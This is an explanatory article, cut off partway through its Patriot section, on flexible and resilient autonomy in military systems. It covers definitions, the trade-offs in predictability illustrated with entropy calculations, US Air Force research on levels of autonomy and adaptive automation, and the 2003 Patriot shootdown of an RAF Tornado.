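# Flexible and Resilient Autonomy in Military Systems, and What Each Costs in Predictability

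## What flexible, resilient and predictable mean

Flexible autonomy and resilient autonomy are two approaches to designing military machines that can work without constant human direction. In a flexible design, control of a task shifts between a person and the machine during a mission, so the machine does more of the task at some times than at others. A resilient design lets a machine keep performing its essential functions after damage, faults, jamming or attack, though perhaps less well. Armed forces pursue both because no designer can foresee all the conditions of a battle and an enemy will try to make those conditions worse.

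Each approach requires the machine to change its behaviour. A drone that flies one fixed route and crashes as soon as its radio fails is easy to predict but not very useful. One that can choose another route, take over a task from an overloaded pilot or keep flying with a damaged wing is more useful, but the people around it may find it harder to predict. How much harder depends on who those people are and what they know. It also depends on what "flexible", "resilient" and "predictable" mean, because designers, testers and regulators do not all use these terms in the same way.

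### Automation, autonomy and levels of autonomy

Automation is an older and narrower idea than autonomy. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, describes traditional automation as a system that runs with little or no help from an operator but can perform only the specific actions its designers gave it. An autopilot that holds a heading is an example. Autonomy is a machine's ability to pursue a set goal without step-by-step human direction, including in situations nobody specifically programmed it to handle. An operator might order an autonomous aircraft to search a valley and let its software choose the path, height and camera angle. *Autonomous Horizons*, which did not set official policy, treats the difference as one of degree and describes autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation".

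Autonomy is different from artificial intelligence, though people often confuse the two. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of carrying out that task. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) similarly distinguishes a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals from its ability to work out the best course of action. Software that recognises tanks in video may be very capable, but it has no autonomy if it only draws boxes on an analyst's screen. Autonomy also doesn't depend on whether a machine has a crew. A pilot on the ground can steer an uncrewed aircraft by radio throughout its flight, and a crewed fighter can contain functions that run without the pilot.

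UNIDIR also stresses that autonomy is a matter of degree. A level of autonomy is how much of a given function the machine performs, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and the Air Force paper names several steps in between. Each function has its own level, so an aircraft may steer itself entirely while a person picks every target. American policy on weapons also goes by function, classing a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An aircraft that flies itself from take-off to landing can therefore still fall outside the class.

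### Who decides, and whether the function survives

In the US Air Force's account, flexible autonomy means that control of a function, a subsystem or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between the airman and the system as circumstances change. The argument for it is that no autonomous system will work perfectly in every situation, so a person must be able to take over any function and later hand it back.

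Automation is adaptable if the human changes the level of autonomy and adaptive if the system does. A pilot who switches the autopilot off knows that it is off. If the software switches it off, the pilot has to learn this from a display, a sound or a change in the aircraft's motion, and until then will expect the aircraft to behave as if the autopilot were still on.

Resilient autonomy means that a system can keep performing its function despite failures or attacks, whether or not a person is involved. *Autonomous Horizons* treats the ability to compensate for system failures as a mark of autonomy, and it describes satellite networks that could reconfigure themselves under attack to preserve their essential functions. A design can have either flexibility or resilience without the other. A drone may hand control smoothly to its pilot and take it back, yet be unable to function once the radio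 link fails. A missile that switches to a second means of navigation when an enemy jams the first is resilient to that jamming, though nobody can direct it after launch. The two aims can even conflict, because handing control to a distant person requires a working link, while one way to survive jamming is to operate without one.

Resilience has proved harder to define than flexible autonomy, which the Air Force could define in a sentence or two. In 2021 NASA set up two working groups to study resilience for future systems in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. *Resiliency in Future Cislunar Space Architectures* (Hay, Craven and colleagues, 2022) reports that the participants could not agree on a single definition, and collects definitions from nine documents. Some concern the survival of a military mission under hostile action. A 2011 presidential directive is about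 withstanding emergencies and recovering from them. The contractor TASC required systems to heal themselves without human intervention, which comes close to resilient autonomy, but a good human repair crew could meet most of the other definitions just as well. A contingency planning guide from NIST, the US standards agency, treated resiliency as an end-state for organisations.

In place of a definition the groups produced a grid. Its rows list where a stressor can come from: the natural environment, human interaction, the system's own design and flaws, or the outside support on which the system relies. Its columns list five things a resilient system can do:

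- preempt, by acting or allocating resources before the stressor arrives;
- withstand, by keeping full or partial capability through its inherent qualities;
- react, by acting to avoid or reduce the harm;
- recover, by returning to the original operating state;
- evolve, by changing its normal state so as to perform better next time.

The technology group used the grid to generate a database of 52 technical capabilities. The grid was more a tool for brainstorming than for measurement, and Hay and colleagues left applying it to actual designs for later work.

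The grid does not cover predictability, but its columns plainly differ in how much they would reduce it. Thicker shielding helps a spacecraft withstand radiation without changing its behavior. A spacecraft that reacts departs from its normal routine, and its operators need to know how. Recovery returns a system to the state that engineers tested, whereas evolution changes it until the test record no longer describes it. Two systems can therefore both be called resilient when one behaves exactly as it did when delivered and the other behaves very differently.

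### Reliability, robustness and graceful degradation

Three other terms overlap with resilience. Reliability is the probability that a system will run without failure for a given time under specified conditions, and engineers usually express it as the mean time between failures. *Adding Resilience to Naval Systems for Mission Success* (Allensworth and Schuster, 2019) traces reliability engineering to the Second World War, when armed forces came to depend on complex electronics whose vacuum tubes often failed; after the war, by one estimate, half of the electronic equipment aboard ships was out of order at any given time. The paper points out that reliability is an average over time and a poor guide to whether a particular mission will succeed. Reliability is also of little use for predicting what happens when the specified conditions no longer hold. For example, a satellite-navigation receiver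 in perfect working order is useless under heavy jamming.

Robustness is the ability to take a shock without significant loss of performance. Resilience allows for such a loss, as long as the essential function stays above the level the mission needs or soon returns to it. Allensworth and Schuster describe how the crew of the aircraft carrier *Stennis* had no spare for a failed rotary joint on a communications mast, so they printed one on board. They finished the repair in less than a day, when it would otherwise have taken four to eight weeks. The printed part was probably less reliable than the original, but having the printer made the ship more resilient.

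A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually as parts fail and keeps its essential functions. This gives the crew time to assess the problem and choose a remedy, whereas a brittle system loses performance abruptly at the moment of disruption. Resilience includes both graceful degradation and the recovery of performance afterwards.

Allensworth and Schuster work through a case of navigation under simulated GPS interference. At first, a bad satellite signal corrupts the ship's inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the ship's own motion, and recovery takes a long time even after a good signal returns. Engineers then improve navigation in two steps, neither of which makes the GPS receiver itself more reliable. First they add a monitor, with new procedures, that keeps the bad signal out of the inertial system, which then drifts slowly but stays uncorrupted,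 so the first good signal corrects it at once. Then they add other sources of position, less accurate than GPS but good enough to keep the ship above the threshold for longer.

A brittle system works well inside the conditions its designers planned for and fails abruptly outside them. Yet it can still be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a theoretical paper from researchers at Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, argues that a system which often fails can still be useful if people can tell in advance where it will work, a region called the validity envelope. For example, an operator who knows that a drone cannot land in a strong crosswind will not try it. The obvious way to reduce brittleness is to extend the software to cover more situations, but according to the US Air Force paper, the added complexity makes it harder to understand why the system did something and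 to predict what it will do in a given situation.

### Predictable in what sense, and to whom

The fullest discussion of predictability in the military setting is Holland Michel (2020), *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR. It starts from the idea that an AI system should do what people expect of it. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines*, acknowledges "significant ambiguity" about what the word means for an intelligent system. The institute distinguishes technical predictability, which is how consistently a system performs in use compared with testing, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its individual actions in the field.

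A system's performance can be technically predictable even when its operator cannot foresee its individual actions. For example, a drone may find nine out of ten vehicles both in trials and in war, but its operator may still be unable to say which vehicle it will miss or which side of a hill it will fly around. A UNIDIR event on the subject raised the question of whether some unpredictability is inherent in any complex autonomous weapon in real use. There is good reason to think so, because the broader the goal a commander gives a machine, the more its actions depend on surroundings that nobody can describe beforehand.

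Other writers disagree about whether a system must succeed to be predictable. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, defines a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated within its task limits and yields the intended result. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well one can say what the system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. The second definition is more useful here because it separates predictability from quality, so a machine that fails every time still counts as predictable.

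Predictability also depends on who is predicting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formalises this with a set of possible predictors that share some limit on data, time or computing power. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the outcomes, and a scoring rule penalises it according to how far those probabilities are from what happened. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set can achieve, so it depends on the set as well as on the system.

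The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend only on how winding the road is, so a forecaster with a map can predict them. To predict the failures of two others, the forecaster must also know how foggy it is. For another two, neither fact helps much. If the process is truly random, even the best predictor can't remove all uncertainty. For example, someone who knows a coin's exact bias still can't forecast a single toss with certainty.

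Predictability is how well a particular person can anticipate what a system will do in given conditions, from what that person knows. In a military setting, at least four people try to predict the system: the operator, the tester, the commander and the enemy. The operator has training, a display and perhaps a few seconds. The tester may have the source code, recording instruments and hundreds of repeated runs, but doesn't know what weather and enemy the system will face on a particular day. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that opaque software leads to unknown performance in scenarios that nobody has tested. The commander may not care which route each drone takes, as long as they all stay inside an agreed area.

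Being predictable to an enemy is a weakness because the enemy can prepare. If a defender knows that a certain drone always turns for home when it loses its radio link, a jammer is enough to end the attack, and a gun placed along the return path may shoot the drone down. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a subtler version of this weakness. Developers often adapt large, freely available image-recognition models, retraining only a small part for the new task. An enemy can download the same model, search for inputs that produce wrong answers, and expect many of them to work against the weapon too. If every weapon in a force uses the one best model, finding a single weakness defeats them all. The paper recommends using a diverse set of models and regularly modifying or rebuilding them.

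Feldman and colleagues see a tension between the need for systems that predictably do the right thing and the need for systems that respond to unpredictable conditions. In discussing software that detects cyberattacks, they also note that greater adaptability can make a classifier easier to manipulate. A force can end up with a machine that its own operators can no longer predict and that an enemy has learned to manipulate.

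Secrecy is another way to make a system hard for an enemy to predict, and it has fewer drawbacks. Feldman and colleagues describe how American warships with the Aegis combat system prepare for each deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. The crew can know what a package does without the enemy knowing.

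### A drone that loses its link

A small calculation using standard information theory can illustrate how these points differ. It is not a result from the literature on military autonomy.

A drone on its way to a target suffers a lost link, the loss of the communication channel to its operator. It may return to base, loiter where it is in the hope of regaining contact, attack the target that the operator had already chosen, or search for a new target. (American policy restricts the last of these for some weapons.) Entropy, written H, measures a person's uncertainty about which response will follow. For responses with probabilities p₁ to p₄ it is

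H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. If the four responses are equally likely as far as the operator can tell, H is 2 bits: it would take two yes-or-no questions to settle the matter. If the operator set the response before take-off, and the drone will certainly follow it, H is zero. If the operator thinks a return has a 70% chance and each of the others 10%, H is about 1.36 bits.

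Low entropy alone does not make a machine predictable, because the operator may be confident and wrong. Suppose the operator gives a 97% probability to a return and 1% to each of the three other outcomes, when all four are equally likely. The entropy of that forecast is only 0.24 bits. One common scoring rule penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. Under that rule, the confident operator's average penalty is about 5 bits, while an operator who gave each outcome 25% would have a penalty of 2 bits. Neither the entropy nor the penalty reflects how serious each outcome is. Even if the 97% is accurate, the 1% chance that an armed drone goes looking for a new target may matter more than anything else in the forecast.

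A commander with forty such drones mainly needs to know whether their responses are linked. If each drone responds independently, the commander can expect about ten drones to give each of the four responses. If the drones share a hidden setting, all forty will do the same thing, but the commander cannot predict what. The uncertainty about any single drone is 2 bits in both cases.

The same formula, applied to what the enemy knows, gives the enemy's uncertainty. If the operator picks one of the four responses at random before each flight, loads it and keeps it secret, the operator has zero bits of uncertainty and the enemy has 2. If the drone's software makes the random choice in flight, both have 2. But if the operator loads the same response every time, the enemy learns it the first time it watches a link fail, and a captured drone may also reveal the setting.

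Flexible and adaptive machines add a complication, because their response depends on something inside them that can change. Let B be the behaviour, K what the operator knows, and θ the hidden mode or adapted setting. A mode is a setting under which a system follows one set of rules and not another. Uncertainty about the behaviour alone cannot exceed uncertainty about the behaviour and the mode together, and the joint uncertainty splits into two parts, which gives

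H(B|K) ≤ H(B|K,θ) + H(θ|K).

The vertical bar means "given". H(B|K,θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if the operator also knew the mode, and H(θ|K) is the uncertainty about the mode. (A setting that varies continuously has to be rounded to separate values before the inequality applies.)

Suppose the drone has a cautious mode, in which it returns or loiters with equal probability, and a persistent mode, in which it attacks the chosen target or searches for another with equal probability. An operator who has lost track of the mode and thinks the two equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty about the mode, and would still have 1 bit about the response after learning the mode. The total is the same 2 bits as before. An indicator light that shows the mode would remove half of this uncertainty without any change to the drone's software. If both modes instead call for a return when the link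 fails, the operator may be just as uncertain about the mode but has no uncertainty about the response, so the right-hand side of the inequality overstates the uncertainty about the response by 1 bit.

So a hidden mode does harm only where the modes prescribe different behaviour, and then the remedy may be a better display or fewer modes. These remedies help less with an adaptive machine that has retuned itself after damage. A display can show the new settings, but the operator may not know how an aircraft with those settings will behave. That uncertainty is H(B|K,θ), and an indicator light cannot reduce it.

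## The US Air Force's plan to pass control back and forth

In 2013 the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a strategy for autonomy. Its goals included flexible systems in which people and machines work together effectively, coordinated teams of machines, operations despite enemy interference, and safety in unanticipated situations. In 2015 Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's chief scientist, made flexible autonomy central to *Autonomous Horizons*. Her successor, Greg Zacharias, widened the idea in the Air Force's 2019 sequel, *The Way Forward*.

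Endsley wanted each handover between airman and machine to be "smooth, simple and seamless". That requires both to keep track of who is doing what at any moment, which becomes harder as the number of possible ways to divide the work grows.

### Six levels and five reasons to change them

Endsley based the level of autonomy on the machine's share in four parts of a function: carrying out actions, monitoring the situation, generating options and choosing between them. She listed six common levels:

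- Fully manual: the person does everything.
- Implementation aiding: the machine carries out what the person has decided, as when a guided weapon flies to a target that a person picked.
- Situation awareness support: the machine combines data into a picture of what is happening.
- Decision aiding: the machine lists and ranks options, such as possible targets.
- Supervisory control: the machine runs the whole function, while a person sets its goals and can step in.
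- Full autonomy: the machine runs the whole function, and nobody can guide it or step in.

Endsley advised automating only where necessary, and at the lowest level that would do. People keep a better grasp of the situation when the machine gathers information or carries out orders than when it generates options or picks one. Automated decision-making also adds to the operator's workload and generally helps only when that workload is low, although overloaded operators have the most reason to want the help. Theunissen and Suarez similarly argue in Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, that many tasks do not call for high autonomy and that combining human and machine control gives the best results.

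The level of autonomy should change during a mission, and Endsley gave five criteria for choosing it. Trust concerns whether the machine can do this task in the present situation. Verification is the operator's ability to check the machine's work as it happens. Risk is the harm a mistake could do. That harm may be more acceptable once fighting has begun than earlier, when an error could provoke the other side. Need is greatest where the machine offers something a person can't, such as very fast reactions. Partnership means the machine is easy to work with and understand, and the operator can predict what it will do next.

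So predictability is a reason to give the machine more to do. But the five grounds can conflict, and Endsley gave no rule for weighing them. During a missile attack, for example, the need for automation is high, but there is almost no time to verify anything. Trust also varies among operators, who lose it quickly after a failure and regain it slowly. Two operators with different recent experience might therefore set the same aircraft to different levels in the same situation, and a commander who knew the aircraft well but not the operators could not tell which level to expect.

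### When the machine may take over unasked

In most cases, Endsley wanted the airman to decide when to use autonomy, because people who make that choice stay more involved afterward. She allowed exceptions when the airman cannot respond, there is too little time, or serious harm is imminent. Examples include a loss of consciousness or communications, an incoming missile or cyberattack, and an aircraft about to hit the ground. She left decisions to use weapons to humans.

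Her example of full autonomy is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continuously projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant to avoid a crash, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. Pilots can anticipate this takeover fairly well because a single physical condition triggers it and the system always responds with a recovery.

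Endsley also suggested that sensors measuring a pilot's physiological or neurological state might help a system decide when to take over. Pilots would find these takeovers harder to foresee than ones triggered by approaching ground, which they can see, because they can't easily tell how software will interpret a racing pulse. For all such cases, she wanted the machine to display its behaviour clearly and the pilot to have a manual override, though an unconscious pilot couldn't use one. The override also seems to conflict with her definition of full autonomy, which rules out intervention.

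In a mixed-initiative system, either the human or the software can change the level of automation. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) presents this as a compromise between adaptable automation, which gives the human the extra work of choosing levels, and adaptive automation, which removes that work but moves authority to the machine. A mixed system might let the software change the level when time is very short and otherwise leave the choice to the human, which is roughly what Endsley proposed.

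Operators can agree on some of the changes beforehand. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes a "contract" that the operator sets up before the mission, defining when the software's decision takes precedence. It also describes missile defences that an operator can override until a time limit, after which the system acts automatically. Such rules make an adaptive system easier to predict because the operator already knows what will trigger a change, but the operator still has to notice when the trigger occurs.

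### Smooth transitions and too many modes

Endsley also warned designers against adding too many modes. They often add one to handle a new situation or suit an operator's preference, but she noted that even highly trained pilots have failed to understand all the modes of their automated navigation and guidance systems. People who only monitor a machine can lose vigilance after as little as 30 minutes, and they are then slow to notice and diagnose problems. Mistaken beliefs about a mode can be deadly, as they were with the Patriot air-defence system's automatic mode in 2003.

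This warning is in tension with the rest of Endsley's plan, since every combination of levels that flexible autonomy permits is in effect another mode. Smooth transitions may make the problem worse, because a pilot can miss a change that comes without a jolt or an alarm. She proposed making the current mode conspicuous and keeping the pilot and the machine informed of each other's goals. Her example of what can go wrong is a pilot trying to abandon a landing while the automation continues it.

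A simple count gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose an aircraft has five functions: flying its route, pointing its camera, managing communications, defending itself and sharing out tasks with other aircraft. If each function can be at any of the six levels, independently of the others, the number of configurations is

6⁵ = 7,776.

Any configuration can change into 25 others by a change in one function, because each of the five functions has five other levels. Engineers therefore have 7,776 × 25 = 194,400 one-step transitions to consider. If one operator supervises four such aircraft, the four together have 7,776⁴ configurations, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

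These figures overstate the difficulty, since some combinations make no sense, designers would forbid others, and many of the rest would lead to the same behaviour in a given situation. Even so, an operator who considered every configuration equally likely would have log₂ 7,776, or about 12.9 bits, of uncertainty about the hidden mode. Nobody can memorise thousands of configurations, and Endsley acknowledged that autonomous software has too many states to test exhaustively.

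Tying the functions together would reduce this number. If all five always had the same level of autonomy, there would be only six configurations. But the operator would lose most of the benefit of flexible autonomy, because an aircraft that steered itself would also have to manage its own defences.

### Plays

Plays reduce the number of configurations with a smaller drawback. As in team sports, a play is a preset pattern of behaviour that someone calls by name. Barnes and colleagues define plays as predetermined software solutions that an operator calls during a mission to deal with an immediate tactical problem. An operator might tell three drones to search a road and let the software set their heights, spacing and camera angles. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares this kind of delegation to a supervisor instructing a human subordinate in a shared language. The operator still decides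 when to delegate, so plays are a form of adaptable automation.

Suppose designers provide 12 plays and each one fixes the level of all five functions. The operator then has 12 configurations to learn instead of 7,776, and the maximum uncertainty about the configuration falls from 12.9 bits to about 3.6. One play can also set the levels for a whole team, so four aircraft that always act together would still have only 12 configurations. The reduction is smaller if the operator can adjust a play. If the operator could change the level of any one function, each play would have 25 variants as well as its standard form, for a total of up to 12 × 26 = 312 configurations.

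An operator who knows the play still cannot predict everything the aircraft will do, because the software may choose a different path each time it searches the same road. Fewer modes can therefore leave more uncertainty about behaviour within each mode. Endsley noted that people become less aware of the situation when they queue up tasks, and she wanted interfaces to compensate by showing what the machine plans to do. Plays also cover only the situations that somebody anticipated. In any other situation, the operator has to use a play that fits badly or return to more manual control.

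Air Force researchers have tried to make that return easy. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes FLEX-IT, an interface that let an operator switch between flying an uncrewed aircraft by stick and throttle and calling plays by voice. Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft gave it favourable ratings and comments after seeing storyboards and a demonstration. In a later evaluation, pilots and video-game players who used a version for several aircraft in 90-minute sessions found it promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. These findings are mostly opinions about the interface, so they don't show that operators would perform better with it in combat.

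One of its intermediate controls, which the researchers called the "noodle", is particularly useful for prediction. It is a bendable line that extends from the nose of the aircraft's symbol on a map. The operator shapes the line with the stick and throttle, and it becomes the aircraft's path for the near future. Drawing a path usually took less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimated that this would take 90% less of the operator's attention time than flying the same path by hand, although they calculated the flying time instead of measuring it. The line also shows the operator where the aircraft will go, which a label showing the current mode cannot do.

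The Air Force later built plays into a larger prototype, IMPACT, described in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017). IMPACT combined software for assigning vehicles to tasks, planning routes and recommending courses of action, so that one operator could direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles with high-level play commands.

### Experiments with one operator and several aircraft

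The Air Force Research Laboratory has tested these ideas in a simulation in which one person supervises several uncrewed aircraft. Ruff and Calhoun review experiments conducted there between 2008 and 2013. Participants assigned imaging jobs to aircraft, rerouted the aircraft and analysed the images. The researchers could set a different level of automation for each task.

In the first experiment, participants supervised one or three aircraft and planned routes at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because the software sometimes made mistakes and they spent time checking its answers.

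In another experiment, participants assigned jobs to the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft. Each task had a low and a high level of automation. Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Because the workload had been fairly light, the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Similar levels again led to better performance, and the researchers found further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a mistaken belief about how the automation is set. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that finely adjusting the level of automation during a mission could cancel out the benefit of automating at all.

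That is a serious finding for flexible autonomy, because the experiment had only four configurations, with two tasks at two levels each. If people make mode errors with four, an interface that offers thousands will need to show its state much more clearly. The repeated experiment also showed signs of complacency, as participants working at the higher level sometimes missed a wrong route after a series of correct ones.

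The researchers then compared a fixed level of automation for image analysis with an adaptive one, which software raised or lowered based on performance on five kinds of task. Participants did better with adaptive automation, both on the images and on other tasks. They also preferred it and felt that it reduced their mental workload.

However, the software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Automation improved participants' scores, so the scores usually stayed in the range that kept the level high, and participants spent much of their time in the conditions most likely to make them complacent. The researchers changed the thresholds so that the level would fall more easily. In a second comparison with a fixed level, adaptive automation again made image analysis faster and more accurate, and the new thresholds helped keep the level lower.

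Adaptive automation made the system less predictable in both experiments. The number and timing of changes in the level of automation varied considerably between participants, and even for the same participant. This is unsurprising, since the software used the operator's performance as an input. A tester who knew the whole algorithm could still be unable to predict when the level would change for a particular operator on a particular day. The operator might not be able to predict it either, because few people know exactly how well they are performing while they are busy.

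It is also unclear why adaptive automation helped. The software may have given people support when they needed it, or any change of level may have been enough to make them pay attention. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* with 24 people in two groups. The level changed with performance for one group and after set periods of time for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly.

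If that result held up, it would matter a great deal for predictability, because an operator can learn a timetable much more easily than an algorithm that reacts to mistakes. But 24 people are too few to establish that the two methods work equally well. The group with performance-based changes also had significantly more changes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Ruff and colleagues recommended a "yoked" design for the next study. This design pairs each person in one group with someone in the other and gives both of them changes at the same times, so that only the reason for the changes differs.

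Ruff and Calhoun also describe a study in which the same people worked with both adaptive and adaptable automation. With adaptable automation, they could change the level of automation for image analysis whenever they liked. They were slightly better at detecting changes in a separate task than with adaptive automation, possibly because choosing levels kept them alert. But they analysed images slightly more slowly, which fits the view that choosing levels is extra work. The differences were too small to settle which approach is better overall.

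In the adaptable condition, highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest available level of automation, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants tended to choose a middle level, at which the software waited for their consent. Adaptable automation may therefore be predictable to the operator, who has chosen the setting, but less so to a commander who oversees several operators. If an operator is distracted, the software goes ahead under the veto setting but does nothing under the consent setting.

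Research outside the armed forces broadly supports adaptive automation. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined industry-relevant studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when the automation changed in response to events or to the person's state, and when people could see what was happening. These results may not carry over fully to combat, because a factory usually has no enemy trying to trigger the wrong change.

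Combat also makes it hard to say how many vehicles one person can supervise. Researchers often estimate this from how long a vehicle can operate without attention and how long each interaction takes. Barnes and colleagues point out that these measures help only if operators can schedule their attention, and fighting is often too volatile for that. The Army laboratory has therefore tested RoboLeader, a software agent that supervises other vehicles and advises the human operator on changes. In simulated convoy missions, short explanations of its route suggestions helped people avoid misusing the automation, but unnecessary information made their performance worse. An interface that explains everything may therefore fail to make a machine predictable.

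In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues describe STAR-SKY, a newer testbed they built to study how levels of autonomy and the division of tasks should change during missions in the air, on land and at sea. It includes factors that the earlier experiments largely left out, such as fatigue, military doctrine and who has authority over whom. A preliminary study has provided the first benchmark data.

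### Whether levels are the right unit

These experiments mostly varied the level of automation for a single task. In the 2019 sequel, Zacharias defined flexibility much more broadly and described three kinds. Task flexibility lets a machine change its job, for example from reconnaissance to jamming. Peer flexibility lets it act as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, is subordinate to the pilot until it takes over, then becomes subordinate again. Cognitive flexibility lets a machine change how it solves a problem, either immediately or by learning over time.

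All of this adds to what an operator must keep track of. If the aircraft with five functions could also do two jobs and take any of three roles, it would have 7,776 × 2 × 3 = 46,656 configurations. The possibilities added by cognitive flexibility cannot be counted this way, because a machine that learns can acquire methods that did not exist when it was delivered. Endsley had already asked whether freezing such a system after training would make it brittle. Zacharias also wanted groups of machines to be capable of emergent behaviour that their designers might not have contemplated, which is hard to predict.

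People would tell such machines what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, but not how to do it. Zacharias therefore wanted the machines to approach problems much as a skilled person would, or at least to make their reasoning traceable.

Levels of autonomy play little part in that scheme. Zacharias recounts that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, recommended in 2012 that the department stop trying to define them. The Board wanted designers to decide explicitly which mental tasks belong to the human and which to the computer, to recognise that this division may vary with the mission phase and with rank in the chain of command, and to make the resulting trade-offs visible.

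There are good reasons for the Board's view. A level can hide important differences. Two systems may both provide "decision aiding" even though one shows every reasonable option and the other recommends just one. Levels are also hard to compare between tasks. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether offering alternatives for a routing task is the same level as offering alternatives when assigning jobs, and their experiments do not answer the question. *Designing by Degree* adds that many scales of automation fit poorly with the models of the decision cycle that people use to divide responsibility.

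Endsley's levels already meet part of the objection, because each function has its own level, based on how much of the function's four parts the machine does. Her levels also leave out many of the possible combinations. If the machine could either do or not do each part, each function would have 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, and five functions would have 16⁵ = 1,048,576. With six levels per function, there are only 6⁵ = 7,776. Researchers also need a scale of this kind, because without one they could hardly have found that mixing high and low automation slows people down.

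*Designing by Degree* keeps levels but pairs them with team design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems in dividing work between people and machines. That seems a sensible compromise. A level can be a useful label on an operator's display if the operator has learned exactly what it means for that function on that aircraft. It is much less useful to an official telling a manufacturer what to build, because two manufacturers could deliver the same level with very different behaviour.

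## Patriot in 2003: when operators misjudge the mode they supervise

Endsley used the Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system, as an example of how a mistake about a mode can be deadly. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard.

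Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is close to what Endsley called supervisory control.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft in the lower, more crowded sky where Patriot operates. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use that mode.

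The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no losses, and the Army came home with great confidence in the mode. Hawley warned about this confidence in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

### The Tornado

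The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the first loss. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

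The computer had applied its rules correctly. Its programmers had written broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado for two reasons. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so it did not answer the battery's encrypted query. The battery also had not loaded the simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps partly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have led them to recognise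 the Tornado.

The inquiry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, which is unrelated to the automatic mode. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and a human approved the shot. The British summary also describes the crew as launching the missile. If that is right, the crew did not misjudge the mode. They knew that the decision was theirs, but they didn't know that the computer's definition of a missile was loose enough to include a friendly aircraft coming in to land. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

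### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

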